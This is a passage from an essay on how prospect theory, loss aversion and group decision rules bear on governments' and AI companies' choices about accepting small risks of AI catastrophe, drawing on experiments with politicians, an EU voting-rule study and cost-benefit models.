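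The details don't fit that interpretation well. If past losses drove the decision, a larger loss should have made MPs more willing to continue, but 81 percent extended the program after a $200 million shortfall and 86 percent after a $50 million one. Anyone who believed the officials would also have expected the new $100 million to return at least $150 million. MPs may have trusted the projection more than citizens did.

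Another task tested the effect of reference points more directly. MPs chose between an economic plan with 3 percent growth and a 3 percent deficit and a plan with 5 percent of each. When the question described the 3 percent plan as existing policy, 69 percent of MPs chose it, but only 34 percent chose it when the question described the 5 percent plan as existing policy. Citizens showed a slightly smaller swing, from 68 to 40 percent. If politicians treat AI policy the same way, they will tend to keep whatever regulation is already in place, whether light or strict. Loss aversion is one explanation for this preference for existing policy, but an MP might also reasonably assume that an existing policy had survived some scrutiny.

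### Why the studies disagree

In *How politicians make decisions under risk*, Fatas, Neugebauer and Tamborero (2007) gave elected politicians a questionnaire on political and public issues and concluded that framing effects do not disappear with expertise. Their earlier drafts were more favorable to politicians. In the working paper *How Politicians Make Decisions* (2004), they wrote that expertise "may weaken" the departure from rational choice, a claim missing from the published abstract. In a draft of *How politicians make decisions under risk*, they wrote that politicians violated expected utility theory but seemed more rational than students, because the politicians were less risk-averse when choosing among gains and less risk-seeking when choosing among losses.

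Linde and Vis (2017), in *Do Politicians Take Risks Like the Rest of Us?*, found that members of the Dutch parliament also departed from expected utility in the direction that prospect theory predicts, but somewhat less than other people did.

The choice of comparison group may explain much of the disagreement. Studies by Fatas and colleagues and by Linde and Vis compared politicians with students, whereas Sheffer and colleagues compared them with the adult population. In the table above, the MPs of 2014 look less susceptible to wording than the students of 1981 and slightly more susceptible than their own voters, so the MPs' answers could support either side. The comparison with the students is rough because they lived in a different place and decade.

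The studies also used different tasks. Linde and Vis offered real rewards for some choices and used hypothetical political scenarios for others, while Sheffer and colleagues asked only about hypothetical policies. Because both the task and the comparison group differed between the studies, we cannot tell how much each one affected the results.

Reviews of the research find that politicians mostly resemble everyone else. Vis and Stolwijk's *In 'A League of Their Own?'* describes political scientist Joshua Kertzer's meta-analysis of experiments that tested both political elites and the public. The two groups usually responded similarly. Significant differences were typically in attitudes, and arose mostly because elites are older, better educated and more often male. An earlier review of 18 traits that could influence political decisions found evidence of a difference between experienced and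 inexperienced people for only six.

Vis and Stolwijk also report their own experiment with Dutch local politicians and students. Both groups read a description of a woman who sounded like a stereotypical feminist, and both tended to rate "a bank employee and an active feminist" as more likely than one of those descriptions by itself, although a combination cannot be more probable than either of its parts. Officials could make the same mistake with a detailed scenario of an AI disaster, since each added detail makes the story easier to picture but less likely to happen exactly as told.

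### What politicians do with small probabilities

The best-established finding about politicians comes from the disease problem, but we can infer little from it about how they would treat a rare catastrophe, such as one with a 1 percent chance, because prospect theory predicts no reversal when the chance of disaster is that low.

Linde and Vis's experiment with Dutch MPs is more relevant because it also tested probability weighting. According to Vis and Stolwijk's summary, the MPs' attitude to risk changed between gains and losses much as students' did, but the MPs were less inclined to overweight very small chances.

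That combination could make politicians less cautious about a rare catastrophe than they would be if they maximized expected value. In the earlier example where both options were losses, ministers who followed prospect theory would give up as much as 2.3 units to avoid the catastrophe, entirely because they overweighted the 1 percent chance. If they weighted that chance at exactly 1 percent but kept the theory's diminishing sensitivity to losses, they would give up at most about 0.5 units, which is less than the expected loss of 0.9.

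With a weighting exponent halfway between the 1992 value and no distortion, they would give up about 1.1 units, only slightly more than slowing would require. These illustrative figures are not estimates for the Dutch MPs, but they show that politicians could follow prospect theory in the disease problem and still lack the caution about rare disasters that the theory usually implies.

### Votes as a reference point

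A student in an experiment has one thing to gain or lose, usually money, but a minister might judge an AI policy by its effects on growth, the number of lives at risk or the next election, and could be ahead on one measure and behind on another. Linde and Vis tested MPs with hypothetical political scenarios that involved both votes and policy. Votes appeared to matter more than policy in setting the MPs' reference point.

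If ministers think this way about AI, prospect theory predicts that a government that expects to lose support whatever it does would be more willing to take risks than one with a comfortable lead, even if both had the same forecasts of AI's benefits and dangers.

Ordinary electoral incentives can also lead a losing party to gamble, as prospect theory predicts. Suppose a party has 45 percent support and needs 50 percent to win. A safe policy would certainly gain it 2 points, while a risky one has a 25 percent chance of gaining 8 points and a 75 percent chance of losing 5. The risky policy lowers the party's expected support by 1.75 points, but it is the only one that can win the election. A leader who cares only about winning should choose it, even if that leader is not loss-averse and weighs probabilities accurately. So a struggling government's gamble on AI would be weak evidence for prospect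 theory.

A focus on votes could also make politicians less sensitive to the size of a catastrophe. A government cannot lose more than all its votes, whether a disaster kills thousands of people or billions. Politicians who cared only about votes would have little reason to fear extinction more than a disaster just large enough to remove them from office.

Elections may also matter because voters can punish a politician for a particular decision. Sheffer and Loewen (2019), in *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives*, gave a modified disease problem to 440 serving local politicians across the United States. The wording changed their choices, as it had the MPs'. Reminding some of them that they would have to answer to the public increased risk-taking, but only among those interested in running for re-election.

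Public scrutiny may lead politicians to gamble, although people often expect it to make them careful. The safe option in the disease problem guarantees some deaths, which a politician may find harder to defend than a gamble that could save everyone. Slowing AI also guarantees some loss. If officials see that loss the same way, scrutiny could make those who want another term less willing to slow AI down.

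Sheffer and colleagues had included a similar reminder in their three-country experiment, with no clear effect. They estimated that 60 percent of MPs chose the gamble without strong accountability and 54 percent with it. The share fell from 65 to 45 percent in Belgium but rose from 52 to 68 percent in Canada. The analysis did not separate MPs who wanted re-election from those who did not, which could have hidden an effect confined to one group. The sample was also too small to reliably detect a modest effect. The American result, however, depends on a difference between two subgroups in a single survey, so it should be replicated before anyone relies on it.

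Electoral pressure might also make politicians impatient, which would matter for AI because the drawbacks of slowing down come before most of the benefits. Sheffer and colleagues asked MPs to choose between $10 million for a community center in six months and a larger guaranteed sum in two years. The 211 MPs who answered consistently needed an average of $14.3 million to wait, close to the citizens' $14.6 million. Mentioning an election raised the MPs' average from $14.0 million to $14.7 million, but the difference could be due to chance.

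### What an EU voting rule implies about loss aversion

Heads of government rarely take part in experiments. In *Are World Leaders Loss Averse?*, Gould and Rablen (2019) tried to infer leaders' loss aversion from a rule the leaders had designed for majority votes in the Council of the European Union, where national governments vote on EU laws. Under the version that leaders negotiated in 2007 for the Treaty of Lisbon, a proposal passes if at least 55 percent of member states support it and those states contain at least 65 percent of the EU's population. It also passes if no more than three states oppose it.

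A higher threshold gives each country more power to block proposals it dislikes, but less power to pass proposals it likes. Gould and Rablen argue that leaders without loss aversion would care equally about both powers, whereas loss-averse leaders would want extra blocking power. Before a country knows what the proposals will be, its expected utility in their model is:

[Pr(it favors a proposal that passes) − λ × Pr(it opposes a proposal that passes)] × V(W)

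Here W is the amount the country gains from a proposal it favors or loses from one it opposes, and V(W) is the value it puts on that amount. A failed proposal has a value of zero because it changes nothing. Raising the threshold makes proposals less likely to pass, both those the country favors and those it opposes. The larger λ is, the more the country gains from lowering the probability that a proposal it opposes will pass.

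Gould and Rablen then assume that the leaders' negotiations ended as the mathematician John Nash's standard theory of bargaining predicts. In this theory, the parties choose the agreement that maximizes the product of their gains over what each would get without a deal, with adjustments for bargaining strength. The model assumes that without a deal every proposal would need unanimous support. Finally, Gould and Rablen find the value of λ for which the model produces the rule that the leaders actually chose.

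In 2019, Gould and Rablen matched the model to the ratio of blocking power to initiating power in the Lisbon rule and got a loss-aversion coefficient (λ) of 4.4. In a revised version (2024), they matched it to the 65 percent population threshold instead and reported a λ between 5.75 and 6.33. By these estimates, leaders would be about two to three times as loss averse as the students in Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 experiment, whose λ was 2.25.

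The estimate is high because EU governments seldom oppose the proposals that come to a vote. About 97 percent of votes under the previous rule were in favor, and no proposal in the data failed. After adjusting for proposals that officials probably held back because they would have failed, Gould and Rablen put the chance that a country favors a given proposal at 97.3 percent. Leaders who expect to oppose fewer than three proposals in 100 should be content with an undemanding rule, but they chose a demanding one. The model can explain this choice only if they cared a great deal about those few losses.

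However, governments may have good reasons to care a great deal about losses. The model assumes that a harmful proposal harms a country exactly as much as a helpful one benefits it. Gould and Rablen defend this assumption by arguing that leaders did not know what the future proposals would be. But if the losses are larger than the gains, they have the same effect in the calculation as loss aversion. A λ of 6 with equal stakes implies the same voting rule as a λ of 2 with losses three times as large as gains, or no loss aversion with losses six times as large. A government that thinks being outvoted on immigration or taxes would be far worse than missing a helpful law could want strong blocking power without any psychological bias.

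The model also assumes that countries' positions on each proposal are independent. But a country may expect to be on the losing side repeatedly with the same few allies, which would make blocking power more valuable. Gould and Rablen also infer each country's bargaining strength from the Lisbon rule, which is the rule they are trying to explain, so their explanation is partly circular.

They find support for their conclusion in earlier EU voting rules. The same method gives a λ of about 2 for the rule introduced in 1958, between 2.9 and 3.8 for the four rules used from 1973 to 2004, and 5.6 for the one used from 2004 to 2014. They also cite Axel Moberg, a member of the Swedish delegation in the negotiations over the last of these rules, who recalled that member states were preoccupied with being able to block decisions.

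The historical figures could equally be a reason for doubt. If λ measures a psychological trait, European leaders became about three times as loss averse in 50 years. The EU gained many members and responsibilities over the same period, which may have made being outvoted more likely and more damaging. Moberg's account shows that leaders wanted blocking power but doesn't explain why.

Gould and Rablen offer two explanations for the high estimates of loss aversion. Elections may favor people who are unusually loss averse, or high-stakes international negotiations may make otherwise ordinary leaders more loss averse. If the second explanation is right, local politicians, who make less consequential decisions, should show less loss aversion than heads of government.

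Evidence on politicians' general appetite for risk does little to support the first explanation. As Gould and Rablen acknowledge, studies have found representatives less averse to risk than the citizens they represent. In one survey, 298 members of Germany's federal parliament and four state parliaments rated their own willingness to take risks at an average of 6.4 out of 10, compared with 4.8 among the public. The legislators still scored higher than citizens of the same age, sex and education. Only about a quarter of those contacted replied, and people may describe themselves as bolder than they are. Someone can also be willing to take risks but give losses more weight than equal gains, so the survey doesn't directly contradict Gould and Rablen's estimate.

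Their model does suggest why governments might insist on a veto in an international AI agreement. With a λ of about 6, countries would accept majority voting only on subjects where each expected to favor at least 85 to 87 percent of proposals. With a λ of 2, 65 percent would be enough. Governments disagree sharply about how quickly AI should develop, so many might expect to favor fewer than 65 percent. They would then demand unanimity even if they were no more loss averse than their citizens.

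### How loss averse people are

Gould and Rablen call leaders more loss averse than the public because other studies put the public's λ at around 2. The largest review of those studies, *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2021), covers 607 estimates from 150 articles in economics, psychology, neuroscience and other fields. The mean was 1.97 and the median 1.69. After allowing for the uncertainty of each estimate and for articles that reported several, Brown, Imai and colleagues put the average between 1.8 and 2.1. About 94 percent of the estimates were above 1, which indicates loss aversion.

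Other ways of combining the evidence give lower estimates of λ. Brown and colleagues describe a reanalysis by Walasek and colleagues, who obtained the original data from 17 articles, fitted the same version of prospect theory to all of them, and found an average λ of 1.31. An earlier meta-analysis of consumers' choices between brands gave 1.49, or 1.73 after adjusting for differences between studies.

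Chapman and colleagues pose a more serious challenge. They found that about half of Americans are loss tolerant, meaning that they give a loss less weight than an equal gain. This is compatible with an average λ near 2, since the average would be exactly 2 if half the population had a λ of 0.5 and the other half 3.5. Most of the figures in a meta-analysis describe whole groups, so the 94 percent above 1 is a share of estimates, not of people.

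But the two findings still conflict over the typical person. If half of Americans are loss tolerant, the median American has a λ of about 1, well below what most studies report. One possible reason is that the studies sampled different kinds of people. However, Brown and colleagues checked whether features of each study explained the variation in λ and found few strong, reliable effects, so this explanation remains uncertain.

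The dispute over λ affects the 1 percent decision only if ministers regard AI's benefits as a bonus, because λ otherwise cancels out. The table shows how large the benefit of continuing would have to be before ministers accepted a 1 percent chance of losing 90 units, with prospect theory's other 1992 parameters unchanged.

| λ | Where the figure comes from | Smallest benefit that would justify the risk |
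|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Illustration of a loss-tolerant official | 1.2 units |
| 1 | No loss aversion | 2.6 units |
| 1.31 | Walasek and colleagues | 3.5 units |
| 1.97 | Mean in Brown and colleagues | 5.5 units |
| 2.25 | Tversky and Kahneman, 1992 | 6.4 units |
| 4.4 | Gould and Rablen, 2019 | 13.7 units |
| 6 | Within the range in Gould and Rablen, 2024 | 19.6 units |

If the benefit were worth 4 units, officials with the λ that Walasek and colleagues calculated would go ahead, but officials with the average λ from Brown and colleagues would not. So a prediction about AI policy can depend on which review of the evidence an analyst uses. If leaders had a λ of 6 and saw AI's benefits as a bonus, they would refuse a 1 percent risk even for a gain worth almost a fifth of the nation's wealth. Governments that go ahead for a much smaller gain must think the risk is lower, count the benefits as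 already theirs, or be much less loss averse than the EU voting rule suggests.

### Choosing the reference point after the fact

Vieider and Vis (2019), in *Prospect Theory and Political Decision Making*, describe dependence on a reference point as one of prospect theory's two central notions. Outside an experiment, the analyst has to choose the reference point, and there is more than one candidate because politicians care about both votes and policy.

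Prospect theory can seem to explain opposite political decisions after the fact, even though it would not have predicted either one. Suppose a government is far behind in the polls while AI investment is producing rapid growth. If it continues to deregulate AI, an analyst can say it gambled because it faced an electoral loss. If it introduces strict safety rules, the analyst can say it was protecting economic gains.

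The same freedom may help political scientists defend very different views of politicians. Sheffer and Loewen list theories that treat politicians as naturally inclined to take risks, as averse to risk, or as a combination of the two. They point out that researchers find it very hard to infer risk preferences from what politicians do in office.

Gould and Rablen avoid choosing a reference point after the fact by openly stating that theirs is the status quo and using it for every country and every rule. A failed proposal therefore counts as neither a gain nor a loss. This reference point could still be wrong. If leaders had come to expect EU laws that benefited them, blocking such a law would feel like a loss, and the model would have to count it as one. Gould and Rablen mention a rival theory in which people compare each outcome with the others they thought possible, but they do not use it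 to estimate λ.

Linde and Vis's finding about votes suggests a way to keep analysts from choosing whichever reference point best fits a decision. If votes usually set politicians' reference point, researchers should use polls from before a decision on AI to judge whether a government saw itself as winning or losing, and should keep to that judgment even when economic forecasts would explain the decision better. They would still have to separate the effects described by prospect theory from the ordinary incentive to gamble when behind. They could, for example, study politicians who are not running again, because losing votes no longer threatens their careers.

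## How group decisions differ from individual ones

Cabinets, committees and company boards make many of the most important decisions about AI, but Kahneman and Tversky tested prospect theory on individuals. The political scientist Jack Levy raised this objection in 1997, when other scholars were using the theory to explain foreign policy. A cabinet's choice depends on who speaks, how members vote and who can block a proposal, as well as on how each minister sees the risk. Discussion might correct the members' errors, leave them unchanged or make them worse, and prospect theory doesn't predict which.

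### Biases in groups with and without a leader

Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022) tested Levy's objection directly in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*. They ran three large experiments on biases that make a country more likely to choose conflict: risk-seeking when facing losses, reactive devaluation (thinking less of a proposal because an adversary made it), and the intentionality bias (a tendency to see harm caused by others as deliberate). Some groups had a hierarchy, while in others the members decided as equals.

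The groups were just as susceptible to these biases as individuals, and neither way of organizing them made a significant difference. Diverse groups were about as biased as homogeneous ones, and slightly more likely to end in disagreement. In Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022), Joshua Kertzer applied the findings to Russia's war in Ukraine. He said Vladimir Putin might take greater military risks because the invasion had gone worse than expected, and that discussion with advisers was unlikely to prevent this.

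All three biases could affect AI policy. Officials in Washington might reject a testing agreement proposed by Beijing that they would have accepted from London, or mistake an accident at a Chinese laboratory for an attack. A government that had lost its technological lead might gamble to regain it. If the experiments are a good guide, group discussion would not make these errors less likely.

The experiments weaken Levy's objection, but they don't show that prospect theory explains AI policy. They tested risk-seeking about losses, which under the theory's 1992 formulas leads a government to gamble only when the chance of catastrophe is above roughly 25 percent. None of the three experiments tested whether groups overweight small probabilities as individuals do, which is the important question when the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent.

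Kertzer (2022) argued in a talk that advisers' attitudes to the use of force influence what a country does, even when its government has a strong leader. The talk was based on records of 2,881 foreign policy discussions between US presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. Kertzer's team estimated how hawkish each of the 1,073 participants was. If advisers also influence decisions about AI, an analyst who knows only the president's reference point is missing much of the explanation.

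### How a vote can magnify a bias

Majority voting can strengthen a bias even when nobody changes their mind. In the three-country experiment, 41 percent of MPs chose the gamble when they read about lives saved and 80 percent when they read about lives lost. Suppose five MPs with these tendencies vote independently. If each has a probability p of preferring the gamble, the probability that at least three of them do is:

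10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The committee's chance of gambling is 33 percent with the first wording and 94 percent with the second. That is a difference of 61 percentage points, compared with 39 for an individual MP, because a vote amplifies whatever preference most members already have.

Real groups may not behave like this. Kertzer and colleagues report that their groups were as susceptible as individuals, not more so. The calculation also assumes that everyone reads the same wording. If some ministers describe slowing AI as a loss of promised growth and others describe it as an insurance premium, someone may notice that they are talking about the same policy.

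### Groups choosing between lotteries

*Are Groups more Rational than Individuals* (Kugler, Kausel and Kocher, 2012) reports that it is still unclear whether groups take more or less risk than individuals. In 1961 James Stoner asked people to advise someone choosing between a difficult problem with a large reward and several easy problems with small ones. Groups recommended the difficult problem more often than individuals did. Psychologists called this the "risky shift", but later researchers also found shifts toward caution. Economists have since compared groups with individuals in choices between sums of money. Among the recent lottery experiments that the paper reviews, three found groups more cautious than individuals, one found no significant difference and one found groups less cautious.

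The way researchers compare groups with individuals could explain some of these contradictions. Ambrus, Greiner and Pathak (2015), in *How individual preferences are aggregated in groups*, put people in groups of five and first asked each member privately what the group should choose. The members then talked without the experimenter present and decided however they liked. A random draw then determined whether the group's decision or one member's private answer would count, so everyone had a reason to answer honestly.

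An earlier draft, *Group versus individual decision-making* (2009), describes the lotteries. The risky one paid $11.50 or $0.30, and the safer one paid $6.00 or $4.80. Both offered the same chance of the higher prize, which rose from zero to 90 percent over ten questions. The draft reports that in 96 percent of decisions, the group chose the option that its median member had chosen privately. With only two options, this is the majority's choice.

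Groups in the 2015 paper were more cautious on average than individuals, but discussion was not the main reason. The median member was more cautious than the average member, so groups that followed the median looked cautious compared with the average. In a lottery where the median member was bolder than the average, the same process would make groups look bolder than individuals. Other members also had influence, including the most cautious, perhaps because arguments for caution are easier to make, but their effects roughly canceled out.

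*How groups reach agreement in risky choices* (Zhang and Casari, 2009) found a shift in the other direction, toward risk. In the experiment, 120 students in groups of three chose between a guaranteed 50 tokens and a chance of winning 150. They could exchange messages for two minutes and had up to three attempts to agree. Groups that were still divided earned nothing. When members initially disagreed, the majority's proposal won 81 percent of the time, but the minority was more likely to win if it favored the option with the higher expected value. In the questions where that option was the gamble, groups chose it 61.7 percent of the time, compared with 57.4 percent for the same people choosing alone.

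Zhang and Casari point out that whether people have a reason to listen to each other depends on what happens if they fail to agree. The students in their study would all lose money if they remained divided. But when legislators can't agree on an AI bill, the existing policy continues, so those who prefer it can get what they want by refusing to compromise.

The odds of an AI catastrophe are unknown, so experiments with vague probabilities are also relevant. Kugler and colleagues describe three. In one, groups and individuals did not differ significantly. In another, groups were more cautious than individuals whether or not they knew the odds. In the third, groups came closer than individuals to treating vague odds like known ones. The last result suggests that a committee might be less troubled by unknown odds than its members would be separately, but the three results together don't support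 a prediction.

### What groups do better and worse

Groups correct some errors. In one experiment that Kugler and colleagues cite, discussion reduced a measure of overconfidence by 24 percent. In another, groups were less prone to myopic loss aversion, the tendency to turn down a good series of gambles because one checks the results too often and is upset by each loss. But groups were worse than individuals at abandoning a failing project after spending heavily on it. A board that has invested billions of dollars in an AI model might therefore find it harder to cancel than its members would if each decided alone.

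Kugler and colleagues distinguish tasks with a correct answer from those that depend on judgment. Groups usually outperform the average individual at tasks with a correct answer, particularly if members can recognize the answer once someone states it, as when a committee checks a calculation in a safety report. Committees have the least advantage on the two most important questions about AI risk. The chance of an AI catastrophe may have a correct answer, but nobody can recognize it, and the question of how much risk to accept has no correct answer.

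### Why discussion changes a group's choice

One explanation for group shifts is that members hear more arguments, or more convincing ones, for one side. Hearing these arguments doesn't guarantee a better decision, because groups tend to repeat information that most members already have and overlook what only a few know. Members also seem more competent to each other when they mention facts the others already know. In a meeting about releasing an AI model, everyone might discuss the danger of falling behind China, while a troubling test result known to only one engineer gets little attention.

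Another explanation, social comparison, is that people want to be seen as sharing the group's values, so they move further in the direction the group approves of. A board that admires boldness would become bolder, and a safety committee would become more cautious. Ambrus and colleagues found little sign of this effect. It should have shifted group decisions in one direction regardless of what members had said privately, but they found no such shift. However, their participants were students choosing between small lotteries, who have less reputation to protect than ministers do.

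People can also learn from each other's choices without any discussion. Viscusi, Phillips and Kroll (2011), in *Risky Investment Decisions*, told participants all the probabilities and payoffs, but seeing what others in the group chose still significantly affected their choices. The researchers suggest that people may be unsure which option is best for them even when they know the odds. Governments and AI companies watch each other closely, so five governments with the same policy may not have reached it independently.

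Group discussion can make people's opinions more or less extreme. Kugler and colleagues report substantial evidence for group polarization, in which members who already lean one way lean further after talking. By contrast, Ambrus and colleagues found that the private choices of people with extreme preferences moved toward their previous group's decision, and that group decisions varied less than individual ones.

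The difference may depend partly on who is in the group. Ambrus and colleagues assigned members at random, which mixed attitudes, whereas AI laboratories recruit people who want to build AI and safety institutes recruit people who worry about it. It may also depend on the task. Their 2009 draft cites an experiment on punitive damages in which discussion moved groups away from the median member's initial opinion. Punitive damages have no obvious upper limit, and neither does the amount a society should give up to avoid extinction.

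Groups also share responsibility. Outsiders often cannot tell which members supported a harmful decision, particularly after a majority vote, so each member has less to fear from proposing something selfish. In Sheffer and Loewen's experiment, local politicians who wanted re-election took more risks when reminded of their accountability, so sharing the blame might make such politicians more cautious on AI policy. But it might also let them approve a dangerous policy that none of them would defend alone.

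Groupthink, a common explanation for reckless group decisions, is the psychologist Irving Janis's term for a failure to criticize ideas because members want to avoid conflict. Kugler and colleagues report that experiments have seldom found the bad decisions that groupthink is supposed to cause, even when the conditions seemed right for it.

None of these experiments concerned AI, and there seems to be no experiment in which groups discussed a stated chance of an AI catastrophe and then decided together whether to accept it. The closest is probably the 2022 forecasting tournament, but its participants did not have to agree on a policy. The lotteries used by Ambrus and colleagues and by Zhang and Casari involved only gains, and their smallest nonzero chances of winning were 10 and 5 percent, respectively, so they can't show how a group would treat a 1 percent chance of a ruinous loss. Even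 lottery experiments would help if they included losses and smaller probabilities.

### Five advisers with different limits

The way a group combines its members' opinions can be analyzed without an experiment. Suppose a president asks five advisers for the highest chance of catastrophe they would accept in return for the benefits of a new AI system. They answer 0.1, 0.5, 1, 5 and 20 percent. The group's limit then depends on its decision rule:

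| Decision rule | Highest risk the group accepts |
|---|---|
| All five must agree to go ahead, so each has a veto | 0.1% |
| Four of the five must agree to go ahead | 0.5% |
| A majority decides, so the median limit applies | 1% |
| Four of the five must agree to stop | 5% |
| The president averages the five limits | 5.3% |
| Any one adviser can go ahead alone | 20% |

If the advisers agree that the system carries a 2 percent risk, three will oppose the project, so a majority vote would stop it. If the president instead compared the 2 percent with the advisers' average limit, the project would go ahead.

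The average is high because one adviser's 20 percent makes up three-quarters of the total. If that person's limit rose to 60 percent, the average would reach 13.3 percent, but the median would still be 1 percent. If a president averaged the advisers' private answers and the advisers then settled on the median in a meeting, the accepted risk would fall from 5.3 to 1 percent. Discussion would seem to have made them more cautious, even though nobody had changed their mind. Ambrus and colleagues warn about the same mistake in research on group shifts.

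Requiring unanimity can produce the strictest or the loosest limit in the table. If all five advisers must agree to go ahead, the most cautious one sets the limit at 0.1 percent, but if all five must agree to stop, the boldest can keep the project going up to a risk of 20 percent. Much AI policy is closer to the second case, because companies can generally build whatever no law prohibits. A demanding voting rule therefore makes it harder to pass safety laws as well as unwelcome ones. Gould and Rablen inferred from one such rule that EU leaders are loss averse, but leaders who adopt such a rule because they fear losses could end up less able to prevent a catastrophe.

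In this example, the decision rule matters more than any bias described so far. The highest limit in the table is 200 times the lowest. In the earlier example, switching from expected value to prospect theory made only slightly more than a threefold difference to the chance of catastrophe at which a government would slow down.

The choice of rule matters this much only because the advisers disagree so widely. If their limits ranged from 0.8 to 1.2 percent, all the rules would give similar results. Such wide disagreement is realistic, since the limits that US national security practitioners chose in 2026 were spread about as widely. No rule can correct an error that everyone shares. If a bias made all five advisers set their limits three times too high, every figure in the table would triple.

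The result can also depend on whether the group votes on the final decision or on its parts. Suppose three ministers estimate the risk of an AI system and state how much risk they would accept:

| | Estimated risk | Highest acceptable risk | Preferred decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First minister | 3% | 5% | Go ahead |
| Second minister | 0.2% | 0.5% | Go ahead |
| Third minister | 3% | 0.5% | Stop |
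| Median | 3% | 0.5% | |

If the ministers vote on whether to go ahead, they approve the system by two votes to one. If they first settle on the median estimate and the median limit, the estimated risk is six times the limit, so they stop. Legal scholars and philosophers call this the doctrinal paradox or discursive dilemma. It matters for AI because professional risk managers recommend estimating a risk separately from judging whether it is acceptable. A cabinet that follows their advice could reach the opposite decision from one that votes directly, even if the members of both cabinets have the same beliefs and values.

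### When anyone can go ahead alone

The last rule in the table, which lets any one adviser go ahead alone, describes rival AI companies and states fairly well. When Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview in April 2026, its decision did not bind other companies that could build a similar model. If the five advisers instead headed five equally capable companies, the least cautious would expose the world to a system with a risk of up to 20 percent, however cautious the other four were.

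The companies in this example differ in how much risk they would accept, but a similar problem arises among companies with identical values and good intentions if each can misjudge the risk. In 2016 the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this the "unilateralist's curse". When several people can each take an action that affects everyone, the one most likely to act is the one who most overestimates its benefits or underestimates its dangers. The more people who can act, the more likely it is that at least one will make a serious mistake.

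Suppose five companies can each release a system that is in fact too dangerous by their own shared standard, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one company releases it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. A rule that required a majority of the companies to agree would reduce this to less than 1 percent. Requiring all five to agree would reduce it further, but would cause the opposite problem with a safe system:

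| Rule for releasing a system | Chance of releasing a dangerous system | Chance of blocking a safe system |
|---|---|---|
| Any one company can release it | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three of the five must agree | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

The second column assumes that each company also has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a safe system dangerous. Requiring unanimity may still be reasonable if a dangerous release could cause a catastrophe and blocking a safe one only delays its benefits.

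These figures assume that the companies make mistakes independently. But the companies use similar tests and hire from the same small group of researchers, so they may all overlook the same danger. If they always made the same mistakes, the chance of releasing a dangerous system would be 10 percent under all three rules, and a vote would be no better than one company's opinion.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that people who could each act alone should consult each other, or hold back if nobody else would act. A company that alone considers a system safe should ask why several capable competitors disagree. Bidders at an auction have a similar reason for caution, because the winner is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. But holding back is a poor rule if the competitors are cautious for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a shortage of computing power.

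The unilateralist's curse can arise without rivalry, but rivalry makes the problem harder. Jones compares the AI race to the prisoner's dilemma, a game psychologists have often had groups play against each other. Kugler and colleagues review studies by Chester Insko, John Schopler and their colleagues, nearly all of which found that groups refused to cooperate more often than individuals did.

Insko and Schopler's team suggested that groups compete more than individuals because members encourage each other's selfishness and expect the other group to be greedy. Shared responsibility may also contribute. Talking before choosing greatly reduced competition between individuals, but it helped less between groups because each distrusted what the other said. A board or cabinet might therefore be more inclined to race than a single leader, even if all its members judged the risk accurately and none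 was loss averse.

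## Whether caution about catastrophe can be rational without loss aversion

A government can give up a great deal to avoid a small chance of an AI catastrophe without being loss averse. In the 1 percent example, a government with ordinary logarithmic utility would give up as much as one that followed prospect theory. Several other decision rules also recommend heavy precautions without giving losses extra weight or exaggerating small probabilities. Some of these rules can also recommend taking large risks, so officials' caution or boldness alone doesn't show that they are biased.

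### What cost-benefit analysis recommends

At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, but that figure doesn't tell a government how much to spend, because spending may do little to reduce the risk. Jones therefore builds a model in which the best share of income to spend, s, satisfies:

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of an average American's consumption. With a 1 percent risk and a deliberately low effectiveness of 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent. The formula does not depend on a reference point.

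In the main case, Jones assumes that spending can remove at most half of a 1 percent risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would lower it only to 0.75 percent. If the danger is ten years away, the best policy is still to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year until then. Halving the value of a life to $5 million lowers this to 8.3 percent.

The recommended spending falls quickly as the risk shrinks. If the forecast risks applied to the next ten years, the AI researchers' estimate of 5 percent would justify spending about 33 percent of GDP a year under the same assumptions, while the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent would justify about 5 percent. For risks below about 0.24 percent, the recommended spending is zero. It is also zero for a 1 percent risk if spending is only a fifth as effective as Jones assumes.

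Because nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran 10 million simulations with risks between 0 and 2 percent and a wide range of values for the other inputs. The best amount to spend was at least 1 percent of GDP a year in about 65 percent of the simulations, and it averaged 8.1 percent. These figures count only the benefits to people alive today. In the main case, giving weight to a future population as large as the present one raises the best amount from 15.8 to 29.5 percent.

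Jones compares these sums with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. The comparison shows that such sums are politically possible, but it is weaker evidence that they are rational. Dread may have driven part of the response, and Jones concedes that 4 percent was not necessarily the right amount.

### How much risk faster growth could justify

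The spending model assumes that someone will build advanced AI whatever happens. An earlier model, by Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, deals with whether to use it at all. AI raises economic growth from 2 to 10 percent a year but carries a one-time chance of killing everyone. Society should go ahead if that chance is below a cutoff:

cutoff = 1 − (welfare without AI ÷ welfare with AI if everyone survives)

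The cutoff depends heavily on the curvature of utility, γ, which describes how quickly extra consumption loses value. Doubling a person's consumption halves the value of another dollar when γ is 1 (logarithmic utility) and cuts it to a quarter when γ is 2. The cutoff falls from 35 percent when γ is just above 1 to 4.9 percent when γ is 2 and 1.9 percent when γ is 3.

In Jones's model, caution can be rational without loss aversion because utility can have a ceiling. This happens when γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value, is above 1. When γ is 2, a year at today's average American consumption scores 6 on Jones's scale, and a year of infinite consumption would score only 7. Ordinary growth would eventually deliver part of that gain anyway. So even if AI made everyone infinitely rich overnight, the largest acceptable risk of extinction would be 7.1 percent. Logarithmic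 utility has no ceiling, so infinite wealth would justify any risk short of certain extinction.

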